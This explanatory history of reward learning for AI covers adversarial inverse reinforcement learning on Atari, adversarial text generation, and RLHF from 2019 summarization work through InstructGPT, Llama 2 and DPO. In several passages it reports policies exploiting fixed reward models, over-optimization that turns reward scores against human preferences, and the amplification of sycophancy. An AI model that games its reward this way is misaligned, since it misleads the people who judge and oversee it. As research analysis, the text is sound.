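The input in these tests was a short list of positions and speeds. Even the simulated humanoid's state has only 376 numbers, whereas an Atari game's has 28,224 after the usual compression of the screen. In *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games*, Tucker, Gleave and Russell (2018) gave AIRL networks suited to images and otherwise changed as little as possible. This version never did better than random play in an Atari game.

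The researchers then tried to repair the method on two games, using eight demonstrations per game from a trained expert program. In Catcher, a simple game of catching falling blocks, the repaired versions came close to the expert's score. Enduro was much harder. The unmodified version scored zero, the same as random play, while the expert scored over 400. The repaired versions scored some points by accelerating and staying on the road, but did not learn to avoid other cars.

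Overfitting was one cause of failure. AIRL trained its discriminator on only the latest 1,024 steps of the policy's play and an equal number from the expert's demonstrations. With so little data, the discriminator could memorize the demonstrations. Tucker and colleagues tested this with new demonstrations from the same expert, which the discriminator often misclassified as the policy's play. Training on play from several past versions of the policy greatly reduced these errors and produced the largest gain in performance. Compressing the images first also reduced the errors in Enduro, but had less effect on the score.

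The scale of the reward was another problem. Reinforcement learning algorithms of this type estimate how much reward to expect from each state and reinforce actions that do better than expected. If an update to the discriminator raises all rewards by 5, every action seems better than expected, although the task has not changed. The researchers therefore rescaled the rewards after every update to keep their mean and spread constant.

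A discriminator can also succeed by using differences unrelated to the expert's skill. *Demonstration-Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (Sestini, Kuhnle and Bagdanov, 2020) studies games that create a new level for each episode. Suppose the demonstrations come from three levels, with 3 objects and 4 enemies, 5 objects and 1 enemy, and 7 objects and 2 enemies. If the policy plays a level with 1 object and 4 enemies, the discriminator can identify the policy's data by counting objects, regardless of how the policy played.

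They let the policy practise only on the levels that the expert had played, so the layout no longer revealed who was playing. After training, they used the learned reward to train a new policy on the full range of levels. In a game about finding a way through connected rooms, 40 demonstrations were enough to get close to the expert. When the policy practised on random levels from the start, 100 demonstrations were too few and it needed 1,000. Both versions included rescaled rewards and more data from the policy, so most of this reduction came from removing the misleading cue. The new policies also outperformed GAIL's on all four tasks. In a maze, they scored 142 on average, against 34 for GAIL's.

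Nearly all these tests used demonstrations generated by programs. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021), Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues varied more than 50 design choices and trained over 500,000 agents, using both artificial and human demonstrations. They concluded that artificial demonstrations are a poor substitute for human ones, and that methods developed on artificial demonstrations may do badly on human ones. The results for GAIL and AIRL may therefore be too optimistic about learning from human demonstrators, which was the purpose of IRL in alignment.

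### Adversarial text generation

Researchers tried the same approach on language, where there is a simpler way to imitate people. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and multiplying the probabilities of the words in a text gives the probability of the whole text. Each normalizing sum covers only the vocabulary, not every possible text, so a program can calculate it exactly. Developers can then do behaviour cloning by maximum likelihood, adjusting the model to make human text as probable as possible.

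Researchers worried that cloning errors would accumulate. During training the model always continues human text, but when it writes, it continues its own output, including its mistakes. Several groups therefore trained a discriminator to distinguish human sentences from generated ones, then used reinforcement learning to make the model's sentences harder to tell from human ones, much as GAIL does with actions.

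Many of their papers reported better sentences but did not check whether the model kept producing the same few. *Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues, 2018) showed that this matters because lowering any language model's temperature setting makes its sentences more fluent but less varied. A lower temperature makes likely words even more likely, until at zero the model writes the same sentence every time. Adversarial training had a similar effect, with variety dropping sharply as soon as it began.

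One artificial test measured only how plausible each system's text was, and lower scores were better. The first adversarial system scored 8.74 and one based on IRL scored 6.91. An ordinary maximum-likelihood model scored 9.40, but 5.50 at a temperature of 0.4.

Caccia and colleagues then varied the temperature of each system to compare quality at equal levels of variety. At every level, maximum likelihood beat every adversarial model trained with reinforcement learning, on both artificial text and news sentences. The adversarial model they built had 300 tuning trials, six times as many as the maximum-likelihood model. Its best versions were trained for a long time with maximum likelihood and then changed slowly during the adversarial stage, which suggests that the adversarial stage contributed little.

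Better engineering solved part of the problem. *Training Language GANs from Scratch* (de Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) describes a model trained without any maximum-likelihood stage. The training used much larger batches of generated sentences, a reward after every word instead of one per sentence, and several techniques to keep the discriminator from memorizing. All 50 repeated runs were stable. The larger batches helped most, because averaging over more sentences makes the gradient less erratic.

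The resulting model performed about as well as one trained by maximum likelihood. It did slightly better on a measure of overall meaning and worse on local grammar. Its perplexity on new text, roughly the number of words it is choosing between at each step, was 154, compared with 42 for the maximum-likelihood model. Perplexity favours models trained by maximum likelihood, but the gap was large.

*Why GANs are overkill for NLP* (Alvarez-Melis, Garg and Kalai, 2022) argued that tuning was not the main issue. A very simple language model might have one probability for each word. If a discriminator detects that "the" is more common in human text than in the model's output, training raises the probability of "the", and so on for other words. If this process ever settles, it reaches the word frequencies in the human text, which a program could have found by counting.

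The argument extends to any model that gives each text x a probability proportional to exp(Σ θᵢfᵢ(x)), where the fᵢ are features of the text and the θᵢ are weights. The gradient for each weight is the difference between the feature's average in human text and its average in the model's text. That difference also measures how well the feature distinguishes the two kinds of text. When no feature can distinguish them, the likelihood is at its maximum. Maximum-entropy IRL has the same gradient when the reward is a weighted sum of features.

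Finn, Christiano and colleagues, however, had suggested in 2016 that adversarial training could be better even where likelihoods are available, if the model is too simple to fit the data. Maximum likelihood then spreads probability over everything in the data and much that lies between, such as nonsensical sentences. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues gave an example themselves. Suppose a model of people's ages can only give equal probability to every age up to some limit. Maximum likelihood sets the limit at the age of the oldest person, 119, so the model puts about 17 percent of people over 100. A discriminator would immediately detect this excess, so adversarial training would favour a lower limit. The two methods conflict because the model is crude, and the conflict disappears when the model can make higher ages steadily less likely. Large language models are far more flexible, so this reason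 for adversarial training has probably become weaker.

These results concern text that resembles human text. They do not rule out a use for rewards inferred from demonstrations, and researchers have since returned to adversarial methods with modern language models.

### What comparisons made easier

Learning from comparisons also required reinforcement learning on a changing reward. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained a policy on a reward model that they kept updating, and they too normalized the model's output. Sestini and colleagues borrowed some of their fixes for AIRL from work on comparisons, including fixed-length episodes, which stop the policy from ending an episode early to avoid negative rewards. When Rahtz tried to reproduce comparison training, he found that it could also be erratic.

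When IRL estimates the partition function Z from samples, a bad policy can make the estimate wrong, which changes the reward in the wrong direction. With preference comparisons, a bad policy produces uninformative pairs, as in Montezuma's Revenge, but the gradient is still right.

A person who prefers one clip to another will normally still prefer it after the policy changes, but a discriminator's label records only who produced the behaviour. Even if the policy drives perfectly, its driving is still labelled as an imitation. Training then pushes the discriminator to rely on irrelevant details, such as the layout of a level. In most preference comparisons, both clips come from the same policy, so details that reveal the source cannot predict which clip the person will prefer.

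Comparisons are also easier to check, because developers can set some aside and test whether the reward model predicts them. A discriminator's accuracy is much harder to interpret, because a high score can mean either that the policy is poor or that the discriminator has memorized the demonstrations.

Experiments with ranked demonstrations suggest that using demonstrations did not in itself cause these difficulties. T-REX and D-REX both inferred a reward with deep networks, but they used the Bradley–Terry loss and so needed no discriminator. Both outscored their demonstrators in Enduro, and T-REX beat GAIL, an adversarial method, in most games. The networks of the period could therefore learn useful rewards from Atari recordings. In *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, Arulkumaran and Lillrank (2021) automatically tuned a range of imitation methods in the same setup, and their main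 recommendation was similarly to consider non-adversarial ones.

Removing adversarial training was not always enough to make IRL work well. Tucker and colleagues cite an earlier attempt at IRL on video games by Eiji Uchibe, who trained a classifier to recognize expert play and then used it as a fixed reward. This method rarely did better than behaviour cloning. T-REX and D-REX used rankings to narrow down the possible rewards. Without rankings, many rewards separate the expert from the policy equally well, and tuning cannot determine which one the expert had in mind.

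The evidence therefore suggests that the Atari failures came mostly from adversarial training and partly from the inverse problem itself. In June 2017 this distinction made little practical difference, because preference comparisons already worked on many of the games, while AIRL appeared only later that year and took several more years to repair.

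## Why comparisons suited language models

While other researchers were still trying to fix adversarial IRL for video games, OpenAI's alignment researchers turned to language models, which suited preference comparisons better than games had. A pretrained language model has learned to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, so it can already give plausible answers to many requests. This gives raters something worth comparing from the start, which they did not have in Montezuma's Revenge. Developers still used demonstrations in training, but they trained the model to copy them directly through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) instead of inferring a reward from them.

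### What pretraining changed

Christiano wanted to move on to language as soon as he finished the 2017 experiment. In the middle of that year he and Alec Radford, who worked on language models at OpenAI, tried the method on an LSTM, then a standard type of neural network for text. The prototype did not look promising enough to scale up. Christiano hoped for a working version in the first half of 2018, but it took until 2019, by which time OpenAI had a much better language model.

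Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, started from a version of that model, GPT-2, with 774 million parameters. In two of their tasks the model continued an excerpt from a book, and raters chose the happiest or the most vividly descriptive of four continuations. Each continuation was at most 24 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), so all four together made a short paragraph. Showing four at once also meant that raters got more use out of reading the excerpt. The reward model's predicted probability for each choice is the choice-set formula with four options:

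P(y₁ chosen) = exp r(y₁) / [exp r(y₁) + exp r(y₂) + exp r(y₃) + exp r(y₄)].

About 5,000 human choices per task were enough to train the model. Raters preferred its continuations to the original model's 88 percent of the time when the goal was happy text and 86 percent of the time when the goal was descriptive text. Training on 20,000 choices brought no clear improvement.

Nobody had written happy or descriptive continuations for GPT-2 to copy. It could already write both, so the comparisons only had to make it do so more often. The reward model also benefited from pretraining, because it started as the same pretrained network, with the final layer replaced by one that outputs a score. In the 2017 Atari experiments, by contrast, the reward model had to learn both to interpret the screen and to predict people's choices from the same 5,500 comparisons.

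Summarization was harder. The team collected 60,000 judgments for a dataset of Reddit posts and another 60,000 for one of news articles. Raters preferred the trained model's summaries to human-written ones for 96 percent of the Reddit posts and 84 percent of the articles. But the model had mostly learned to copy whole sentences, and raters slightly preferred the first three sentences of the text to the model's summaries.

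Copying sentences keeps a summary accurate. The researchers checked 30 of the model's summaries from each dataset and found 26 accurate in one and 29 in the other, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained on human-written summaries. But they suspected that some raters looked for copied sentences as a quick test of accuracy and paid less attention to anything else. Researchers and raters picked the same summary out of four less than half the time, while two researchers agreed about 60 percent of the time.

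Ziegler and colleagues also found that continuous feedback, which the 2017 experiment had relied on, was inconvenient with large models. For the two style tasks, judgments of the original model's text worked just as well. Continuous feedback did help with summaries, where raters preferred the result about 65 percent of the time. But a fault in any part of the system stopped all of it, and a careless rater's answers might already have influenced the reward model by the time the team identified that person. They recommended collecting judgments in large batches and keeping the reward model fixed while the policy trained.

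### Staying close to the reference model

Batches are risky because a policy can exploit a fixed reward model, as it did when Ibarz and colleagues reused theirs on Atari. Language models allow a partial remedy. Ziegler and colleagues adopted from earlier work on dialogue and music a penalty for departing from the reference model:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)].

Here x is the prompt, y is the response and r is the reward model's score. The policy gives the response probability π(y|x), the reference model gives it ρ(y|x), and β sets the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.1, the value used for news summaries, a response loses 0.23 points of reward if the policy makes it ten times as likely as the reference model does, and 0.69 points if the policy makes it a thousand times as likely. The constant k in the earlier calculation of how training amplifies sycophancy is 1/β, so a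 weaker penalty means stronger optimization.

The penalty works because the reference model already writes sensible text and gives gibberish a tiny probability. When the team removed it in a test that rewarded positive sentiment, the policy produced disconnected strings of words such as "easily easily easily". Keeping a robot close to a random reference policy would only preserve random movement.

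The penalty keeps text close to natural language, but the reward model still determines which natural language the policy produces. This became clear when a programming error reversed the sign of the reward but left the pull towards natural language in place. The instructions told raters to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the policy learned to write only fluent, sexually explicit text, whatever the excerpt was about. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only after it had finished.

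The strength of the penalty also matters. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained several policies on the same reward model with different values of β. A little optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, the predicted reward kept rising but people liked the summaries less, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with their preferences.

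### Better summaries than people had written

To address the copying problem, Stiennon and colleagues worked much more closely with their raters. New raters went through paid training, and the researchers discussed difficult cases with them in a chat room. Before seeing the post or comparing its two summaries, each rater wrote down what they understood from the summaries. Raters then agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with each other (73 percent).

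The team started with SFT on about 117,000 Reddit posts and the summaries their posters had added. They then collected 64,832 comparisons. People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained using the comparisons to the posters' own summaries 61 percent of the time. For an SFT model ten times as large, the figure was 43 percent. A 6.7-billion-parameter policy did better than the smaller one, and could also summarize news articles almost as well as a model of the same size trained on news summaries. The policies wrote longer summaries, which accounted for about a third of the gap between the 6.7-billion-parameter policy and the SFT model of the same size.

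These results do not show that people's time is better spent judging than writing. The demonstrations came free from Reddit users of varying skill, while the comparisons took thousands of hours of supervised, paid work. The researchers acknowledged that a fair test would have put a similar amount of labour into high-quality demonstrations, which they considered too expensive. Even at 2,000 hours, each comparison would have taken nearly two minutes on average, against three to five seconds for the clips in 2017. The summaries had fewer than 48 tokens, so writing a careful one might not have taken much longer than making a comparison.

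### InstructGPT and Llama 2

The same approach then moved from one task to almost any request that people type. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that follows instructions. The training had three steps:

1. Contractors wrote responses to prompts, and the team used them for SFT.
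2. Contractors ranked several of the model's responses to each prompt, and the team trained a reward model on the rankings.
3. Reinforcement learning trained the SFT model against the reward model, with a penalty for moving away from the SFT model.

About 40 contractors produced the data. The first step used 12,725 prompts with demonstrations, and the second used 33,207 prompts with rankings. Each ranking covered four to nine responses, which gives 6 to 36 pairs, so the reward model trained on between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs. These are less informative than the same number of independent pairs, because pairs from the same ranking share responses. When the team shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, so they processed all the pairs from each prompt together instead.

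Contractors preferred InstructGPT's responses to GPT-3's 85 percent of the time when both models had 175 billion parameters. Even a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters beat the full-sized GPT-3. SFT accounted for part of this improvement, since the SFT model also beat GPT-3 when GPT-3 was given a carefully written prompt. Contractors preferred the full-sized InstructGPT to the SFT model of the same size about 73 percent of the time.

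That last figure is the best early evidence for adding comparisons to demonstrations. But the two models did not have equal amounts of data, because InstructGPT was trained on the rankings as well as all the demonstrations. Nobody tested what SFT would have achieved with demonstrations for another 33,207 prompts. Writing them need not have been a huge task. For the prompts that contractors made up, the average demonstration had 38 tokens and half had 18 or fewer, whereas ranking meant reading up to nine responses. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that comparisons are not necessarily the most efficient kind of feedback, and suggested that people could edit or criticize responses.

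The computation required gave developers little reason to stop at SFT. For the largest model, reinforcement learning took about twelve times as much computation as SFT, but less than 2 percent of what OpenAI had used to pretrain GPT-3. A full run of reinforcement learning, once the main obstacle to IRL, therefore added little to the total.

In *Llama 2* (2023), Touvron, Martin and colleagues at Meta reported that many of them had initially favoured demonstrations, which carry a denser signal than comparisons. They stopped collecting demonstrations at 27,540 and shifted their effort to comparisons after finding that the model's responses after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) were often as good as the ones their annotators wrote. The annotators' writing varied a great deal, and a model trained to copy it learns from the worst examples as well as the best. The researchers thought people were more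 consistent when choosing between two responses. They also argued that SFT cannot take a model beyond the writing ability of the best annotators, while people can recognize a better response than they could write themselves.

This is the backflip argument applied to prose. It rests on the team's experience and not on a controlled test, but it explains why the balance of data changed as models improved:

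| Project | Largest model trained with human judgments | Demonstrations | Human judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | 774 million parameters | None in the main versions | Best of four: 5,000 for each style, 60,000 for each summarization dataset |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | 6.7 billion | About 117,000 existing summaries | 64,832 pairs |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | 175 billion | 12,725 | Rankings for 33,207 prompts |
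| Touvron and colleagues, 2023 | 70 billion | 27,540 | Over 1 million pairs |

### What was left for IRL to do

Demonstrations had more influence on these models than the name "reinforcement learning from human feedback" suggests. In both the summarization project and InstructGPT, the policy and the reward model started from the SFT model, which was trained on demonstrations, and the policy was penalized for diverging from that model. Both teams also shifted the reward scale so that human demonstrations scored zero on average.

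Human writing also appeared in the comparisons themselves. Stiennon and colleagues report that about 28,000 of their comparisons, or 44 percent, paired a human-written summary with one from a model. A person judged each pair, which mattered because people often preferred the model's summary, whereas the automatic labels in the Atari study by Ibarz and colleagues, like the discriminator in adversarial IRL, always favoured the demonstration.

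A reward model trained on comparisons could already score responses to new prompts and let the policy train by trial and error, so a second reward inferred from demonstrations had no obvious purpose. SFT already used the demonstrations, and inferring a reward from them would have meant returning to something like the adversarial methods that had just failed to beat maximum likelihood. None of the three OpenAI papers compared its results with IRL, so they show that developers could do without IRL but not that it would have performed worse.

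### People and infrastructure

The same few people brought the method from games to language models. Christiano was an author of the 2017 experiment and of all three OpenAI language papers. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI in mid-2017, was more convinced than Christiano that language was the right place to work. In 2018 he started the larger team that produced the first of those papers, and he later moved to DeepMind. Jan Leike worked on the 2017 experiment at DeepMind, took over Christiano's team at OpenAI in 2021 and was one of the two leaders of the InstructGPT project.

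The researchers working on preference comparisons were at OpenAI, which was building the language models they needed. Irving's team had to build much of its own infrastructure for training language models because OpenAI was developing GPT-2 at the same time. InstructGPT depended on GPT-3 and on prompts from OpenAI's customers. Apart from how well comparisons worked on summaries, learning from human judgments also suited the researchers' other plans. Christiano wanted methods in which AI systems help people evaluate other AI systems, and Irving wanted AI systems to debate each other in front of a human judge. Both plans need a policy that learns from judgments, and a better way to infer rewards from demonstrations would not have helped much with either.

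Still, the idea did not depend on this group alone. In 2019 another team independently trained a reward model on people's ratings of 2,500 news summaries and used it for reinforcement learning. Other researchers had applied human feedback to translation and dialogue, and the penalty came from outside the group. Christiano believes someone would have developed RLHF eventually. The people and resources at OpenAI and DeepMind probably explain RLHF's timing and the lack of an IRL baseline in the first large experiments better than they explain why it worked.

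### Would imitation have been enough?

In 2023 Christiano wrote that imitation learning worked nearly as well as RLHF for commercial purposes. He thought the difference between two of OpenAI's models, one trained with SFT and the other with RLHF, was real but modest. A critic objected that ChatGPT had just become a sensation and that RLHF was almost the only thing separating it from GPT-3. Christiano replied that the chat format, easy access and several years of progress the public had overlooked mattered more. In his view, a model trained on good written dialogues would have had a similar effect.

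This is compatible with InstructGPT's 73 percent win rate over SFT, because a win rate measures how often people preferred its responses, not by how much, and a model whose answers were always slightly better would win every time.

In *LIMA* (2023), Zhou, Liu and colleagues strengthened the case for imitation by using SFT to train a 65-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 carefully chosen demonstrations, with no reinforcement learning. Human judges rated its responses as equal to or better than GPT-4's for 43 percent of prompts, and equal to or better than those of an OpenAI model trained with RLHF for 65 percent. The models also differed in their pretraining, so the comparison is weak evidence about RLHF itself. LIMA also relied on human preferences, because many of the demonstrations were answers from online forums that the researchers selected using readers' votes. Collecting a few hundred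 votes of this kind takes little effort and can remove the sort of poor examples that troubled the Llama 2 team.

### Compounding errors

RLHF might also outperform SFT for a reason unrelated to preferences. A model trained by SFT may accumulate errors when it continues its own text, because one mistake can lead to a situation the demonstrations do not cover, where another mistake is more likely. This concern motivated adversarial text generation.

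Suppose a policy has a 0.001 chance of making a mistake at each step, and after its first mistake it gets every later step wrong. On average, it will get 4.9 steps wrong over 100 steps and 18.8 over 200, almost four times as many. As long as mistakes are rare, the expected number of wrong steps is roughly εT²/2, where ε is the chance of a mistake at each step and T is the number of steps, so it grows with the square of the length. A policy that recovers immediately gets only εT steps wrong on average, or 0.1 and 0.2 in the example.

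The quadratic figure is a worst case. The standard way to avoid it in robotics is to let the policy act, have an expert label the situations it reaches with the correct actions, and train on those labels. Errors then grow only in proportion to length. For a language model, an expert would have to supply the right next word at many points in a flawed draft, which is awkward. Reinforcement learning against a reward model also trains the policy on its own output, but people only have to judge complete responses.

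If reducing compounding errors were the main benefit of RLHF, comparisons would deserve less credit, because IRL also lets the policy practise and could reduce those errors using a reward inferred from demonstrations. It is uncertain how far the robotics result applies to text. Language models do fall into repetition, but a clumsy sentence rarely ruins everything after it the way leaving the road ruins a drive.

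### A test of what reinforcement learning adds

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) investigated why training on a model's own responses helps. It used Reddit summaries again and compared two ways of learning from the same human comparisons. The offline method trained the policy directly on the comparisons with direct preference optimization. The online method first trained a reward model on the comparisons. The policy then wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model picked the best and the worst, and the policy trained on those pairs with the same algorithm and settings.

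With GPT-4o as the judge, the online method's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher. A round of online training also improved a policy already trained offline, without using any new human data.

This is surprising because the labels for the new summaries come from a reward model trained only on the original comparisons, so they add no information about what people want. Swamy and colleagues proved that the two methods give the same policy if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of reward functions and training finds the exact optimum. They then looked for the assumption that fails in practice.

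Nearly tripling the number of posts used for online training hardly changed the win rate, so more practice did not seem to be the answer. The team also analyzed training that raises the probability of each human demonstration and lowers the probability of a response the model has just written, with equal weight on both. They proved that the second part has no effect on average, which leaves only SFT. The model writes its likely responses more often and so lowers their probability more often, but its probabilities must still add up to one, and the changes cancel out. The proof applies to one simple form of the loss, but it shows that generating text is not useful unless something distinguishes the better responses from the worse.

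The explanation that survived testing was that a good summary is easier to recognize than to write. Similarly, learning a reward for a maze only requires recognizing routes that reach the exit without going through a wall, while learning a policy requires knowing the right direction at every junction. A reward model can therefore learn a fairly simple standard from limited data, and reinforcement learning then looks only for policies that do well by that standard. Offline training has to search among all policies, including many that fit the comparisons without following any simple standard. Consistent with this explanation, a reward model much smaller than the policy picked out good summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy.

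The explanation predicts that online training should lose its advantage when judging is as hard as writing. The team tried two such cases:

| Task | Why judging is no easier | Advantage of online training |
|---|---|---|
| Two-word summaries | There is almost nothing to plan | About 1 percentage point at most |
| Summaries scored by their word overlap with one human-written summary | The scorer has to know that summary, and anyone who knows it can copy it | None |

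Both results agree with the prediction, but neither rules out compounding errors. Mistakes cannot accumulate in a two-word summary, so that theory also predicts a small advantage. In the word-overlap test, the reward model had no access to the human-written summary and may have been inaccurate, in which case training against it would not help under any theory. Swamy and colleagues dismissed compounding errors mainly by argument. They reasoned that a policy that practises can learn to recover from a mistake, but a language model cannot delete a word it has written. However, it can write that the last step was wrong and start again, and models trained to reason at length often do. The experiments used only summaries, so the question remains open for long answers.

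Their favoured explanation, that a reward function is often a simpler description of a task than a policy, is also an argument Ng and Russell made for IRL in 2000. If that is why RLHF beats offline training, it is a reason to learn a reward from whatever data is available, including demonstrations, but it does not explain why the data had to be comparisons.

### The current mix

By 2025, laboratories were combining several sources of reward. For mathematics and programming, a program can often check the final answer or run the code, without a reward model or human judgment. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its reasoning model R1 in four stages. The first was SFT on a few thousand long worked solutions, the second was reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks, and the third was SFT on about 800,000 examples. In the last stage, automatic checks provided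 the reward for reasoning tasks, and reward models trained on preferences provided it for general requests.

Most of those 800,000 examples were solutions that the model itself had written and that had passed a check. People used to supply demonstrations before a machine could do a task, but here demonstrations were a way to store the results of reinforcement learning and pass them to the next stage.

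AI judges now make many of the comparisons. For Kimi K2, released in July 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot AI used automatic checks where it could. For open-ended requests, the model compared pairs of its own responses against written criteria, replacing the person who chose between them in the 2017 format. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, describes training the network to predict the outputs of a well-behaved AI (SFT), as well as several kinds of reinforcement learning.

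## Preference training reinterpreted as inverse reinforcement learning

Since 2023, several researchers have argued that preference training is still a form of IRL. Some mean only that both methods fit a reward function to human choices. Others make the more specific claim that a language model trained on comparisons contains, in its probabilities, the reward function for which it is optimal. The strongest version extends this claim to models that have only learned to predict the next word of human text. These claims differ in how well the evidence supports them and in how much they help explain why practice changed.

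### A question of definition

If IRL means inferring a reward from any human choice, then learning from comparisons is IRL. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derived one from the other by cutting the choice set down to two, much as in Jeon and colleagues' theory, but also weighted each response by its probability under the reference model:

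P(y₁ chosen) = π_ref(y₁) exp[r(y₁)/β] / {π_ref(y₁) exp[r(y₁)/β] + π_ref(y₂) exp[r(y₂)/β]}.

Here π_ref(y) is the probability that the reference model gives response y, and β is the strength of the penalty for departing from that model. The formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model if β is 1 and the reference model gives both responses the same probability.

That condition matters. Suppose two responses are equally good, but one is a stock phrase that the reference model writes nine times as often as the other. The formula predicts that the person will choose the stock phrase 90 percent of the time, whereas the Bradley–Terry model predicts 50 percent. The formula's prediction makes sense for someone writing a response, since people do fall back on stock phrases, while the Bradley–Terry prediction makes sense for someone comparing two finished responses.

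In 2017, Christiano and colleagues had made the narrower claim that their method was an instance of cooperative IRL. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines this as a game in which only the human knows a parameter θ of the shared reward. The game was meant to repair two flaws in ordinary IRL. First, a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning and adopts the inferred reward as its own will try to get coffee for itself. Cooperative IRL solves this by making the human's reward the robot's fixed objective. Second, efficient behaviour is often poor teaching, a problem that Leike and colleagues later raised.

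In their example, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple 1 − θ. If θ is 0.49, the person slightly prefers staples and would make two of them if they ignored the robot. A robot that expects this, and began with no idea of θ, would infer only that θ is below 0.5 and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, they lose 0.02 on their own two items but can signal that they hardly care which kind they get. The robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50.

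Comparisons avoid both flaws when treated as moves in this game, because a rater judges the robot's behaviour and answers to inform it. But the 2017 algorithm did not solve the game. In an optimal solution, the person considers how each move will change the robot's beliefs, and the robot takes its remaining uncertainty about θ into account. Christiano and colleagues assumed that raters judge each comparison only by the behaviour shown, and their algorithm gave the policy only the average of its reward models' predictions.

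A year later, Leike and colleagues defined reward modelling as learning a reward from a user's feedback and then optimizing it. They counted demonstrations as one form of feedback, alongside preferences and examples of goal states, and gave guided cost learning and GAIL as examples of learning from demonstrations. Their definition makes IRL a kind of reward modelling, while Zeng's makes RLHF a kind of IRL. No experiment could decide between the two definitions, and neither helps to explain why developers stopped using demonstrations to learn rewards.

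### The reward inside a preference-trained policy

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) showed mathematically that a single network can serve as both reward model and policy.

RLHF maximizes the average of the penalized reward that Ziegler and colleagues used,

r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

over the responses y that the policy π writes to a prompt x. The best policy has the form used earlier to calculate how training amplifies sycophancy:

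π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp[r(x, y)/β] / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over every possible response. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

Substituting this for the reward in the first expression gives β log Z(x) − β log [π(y|x) / π*(y|x)]. The first term does not depend on the policy. The average of the remaining logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise, so no policy can do better than π*.

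Researchers already knew this solution but could not easily use it, because Z(x) is a partition function, the same kind of sum that made IRL so expensive. Rafailov and colleagues saw that a comparison removes it. Both responses answer the same prompt, so β log Z(x) appears in both rewards and cancels when the Bradley–Terry model takes their difference:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp[r̂(x, y₂) − r̂(x, y₁)]), where r̂(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)].

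Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the policy until the implicit reward, r̂, fits people's choices as closely as possible. The policy does not have to generate any text during training.

Suppose that β is 0.1, and that training doubles the probability of one answer and halves that of another. The implicit rewards are 0.1 × ln 2, or about 0.07, and −0.07. The implied probability that a person prefers the first answer is about 0.53. For that probability to reach 0.73, training has to multiply the ratio of the first answer's probability to the second's by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If each answer is 100 tokens long, training can do this by making every token of the first only about 5 percent more likely and every token of the second about 5 percent less likely.

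Each DPO training step raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other. The step is larger when the implicit reward gave more probability to the wrong choice, as in ordinary reward model training. Without this weighting, the language model could degenerate. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO was better than RLHF at controlling the sentiment of text and at least as good at summarization and single-turn dialogue.

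Comparisons determine the reward only up to a term that depends only on the prompt. Adding 5 to the reward of every answer to one prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the best policy. The implicit reward can therefore rank answers to the same prompt, but not answers to different prompts.

The equivalence between DPO and RLHF can also fail when the comparisons don't cover every possible answer. Zeng and colleagues repeat an example with three possible answers. The reference model gives each of the first two half the time and never gives the third. The only comparison ranks the first answer above the second. RLHF then puts all the probability on the first answer, because the penalty rules out anything that the reference model never writes. But the DPO loss reaches its minimum once the second answer has no probability, so the model may put nearly all the probability on the third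 answer, which nobody has judged. Zeng and colleagues also cite a test on conversations in which GPT-4 preferred the RLHF model's response 42 percent of the time and the DPO model's 30 percent; the rest were ties. This is in line with the advantage that Swamy and colleagues found for training on a model's own responses.

### From whole answers to single words

In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) extended the result to single tokens. The state s is now the text so far, and the action a is the next token. In reinforcement learning, the Q-value Q(s, a) is the total reward expected from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The value V(s) is the total reward expected from state s onwards. Under the penalized objective, the optimal policy chooses token a with probability exp{[Q(s, a) − V(s)]/β}.

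Language models already have this form. The network calculates a score for each token, called a logit, and the token's probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. One can therefore read the logits as Q-values. The implicit reward for a single token is then

β log [π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)] = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s),

where s′ is the text with the new token added. The two values are a case of potential shaping, the harmless ambiguity that also affects IRL. Over a complete response they cancel, except for the value of the prompt.

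Suppose, for example, that every response consists of two words, each either A or B. The reference model picks A or B with equal probability at each position, β is 1, and people value the response AA at 2 and every other response at 0.

| Response | True reward | Implicit reward, first word | Implicit reward, second word | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 2 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 1.05 |
| AB | 0 | 0.48 | −1.43 | −0.95 |
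| BA or BB | 0 | −0.95 | 0 | −0.95 |

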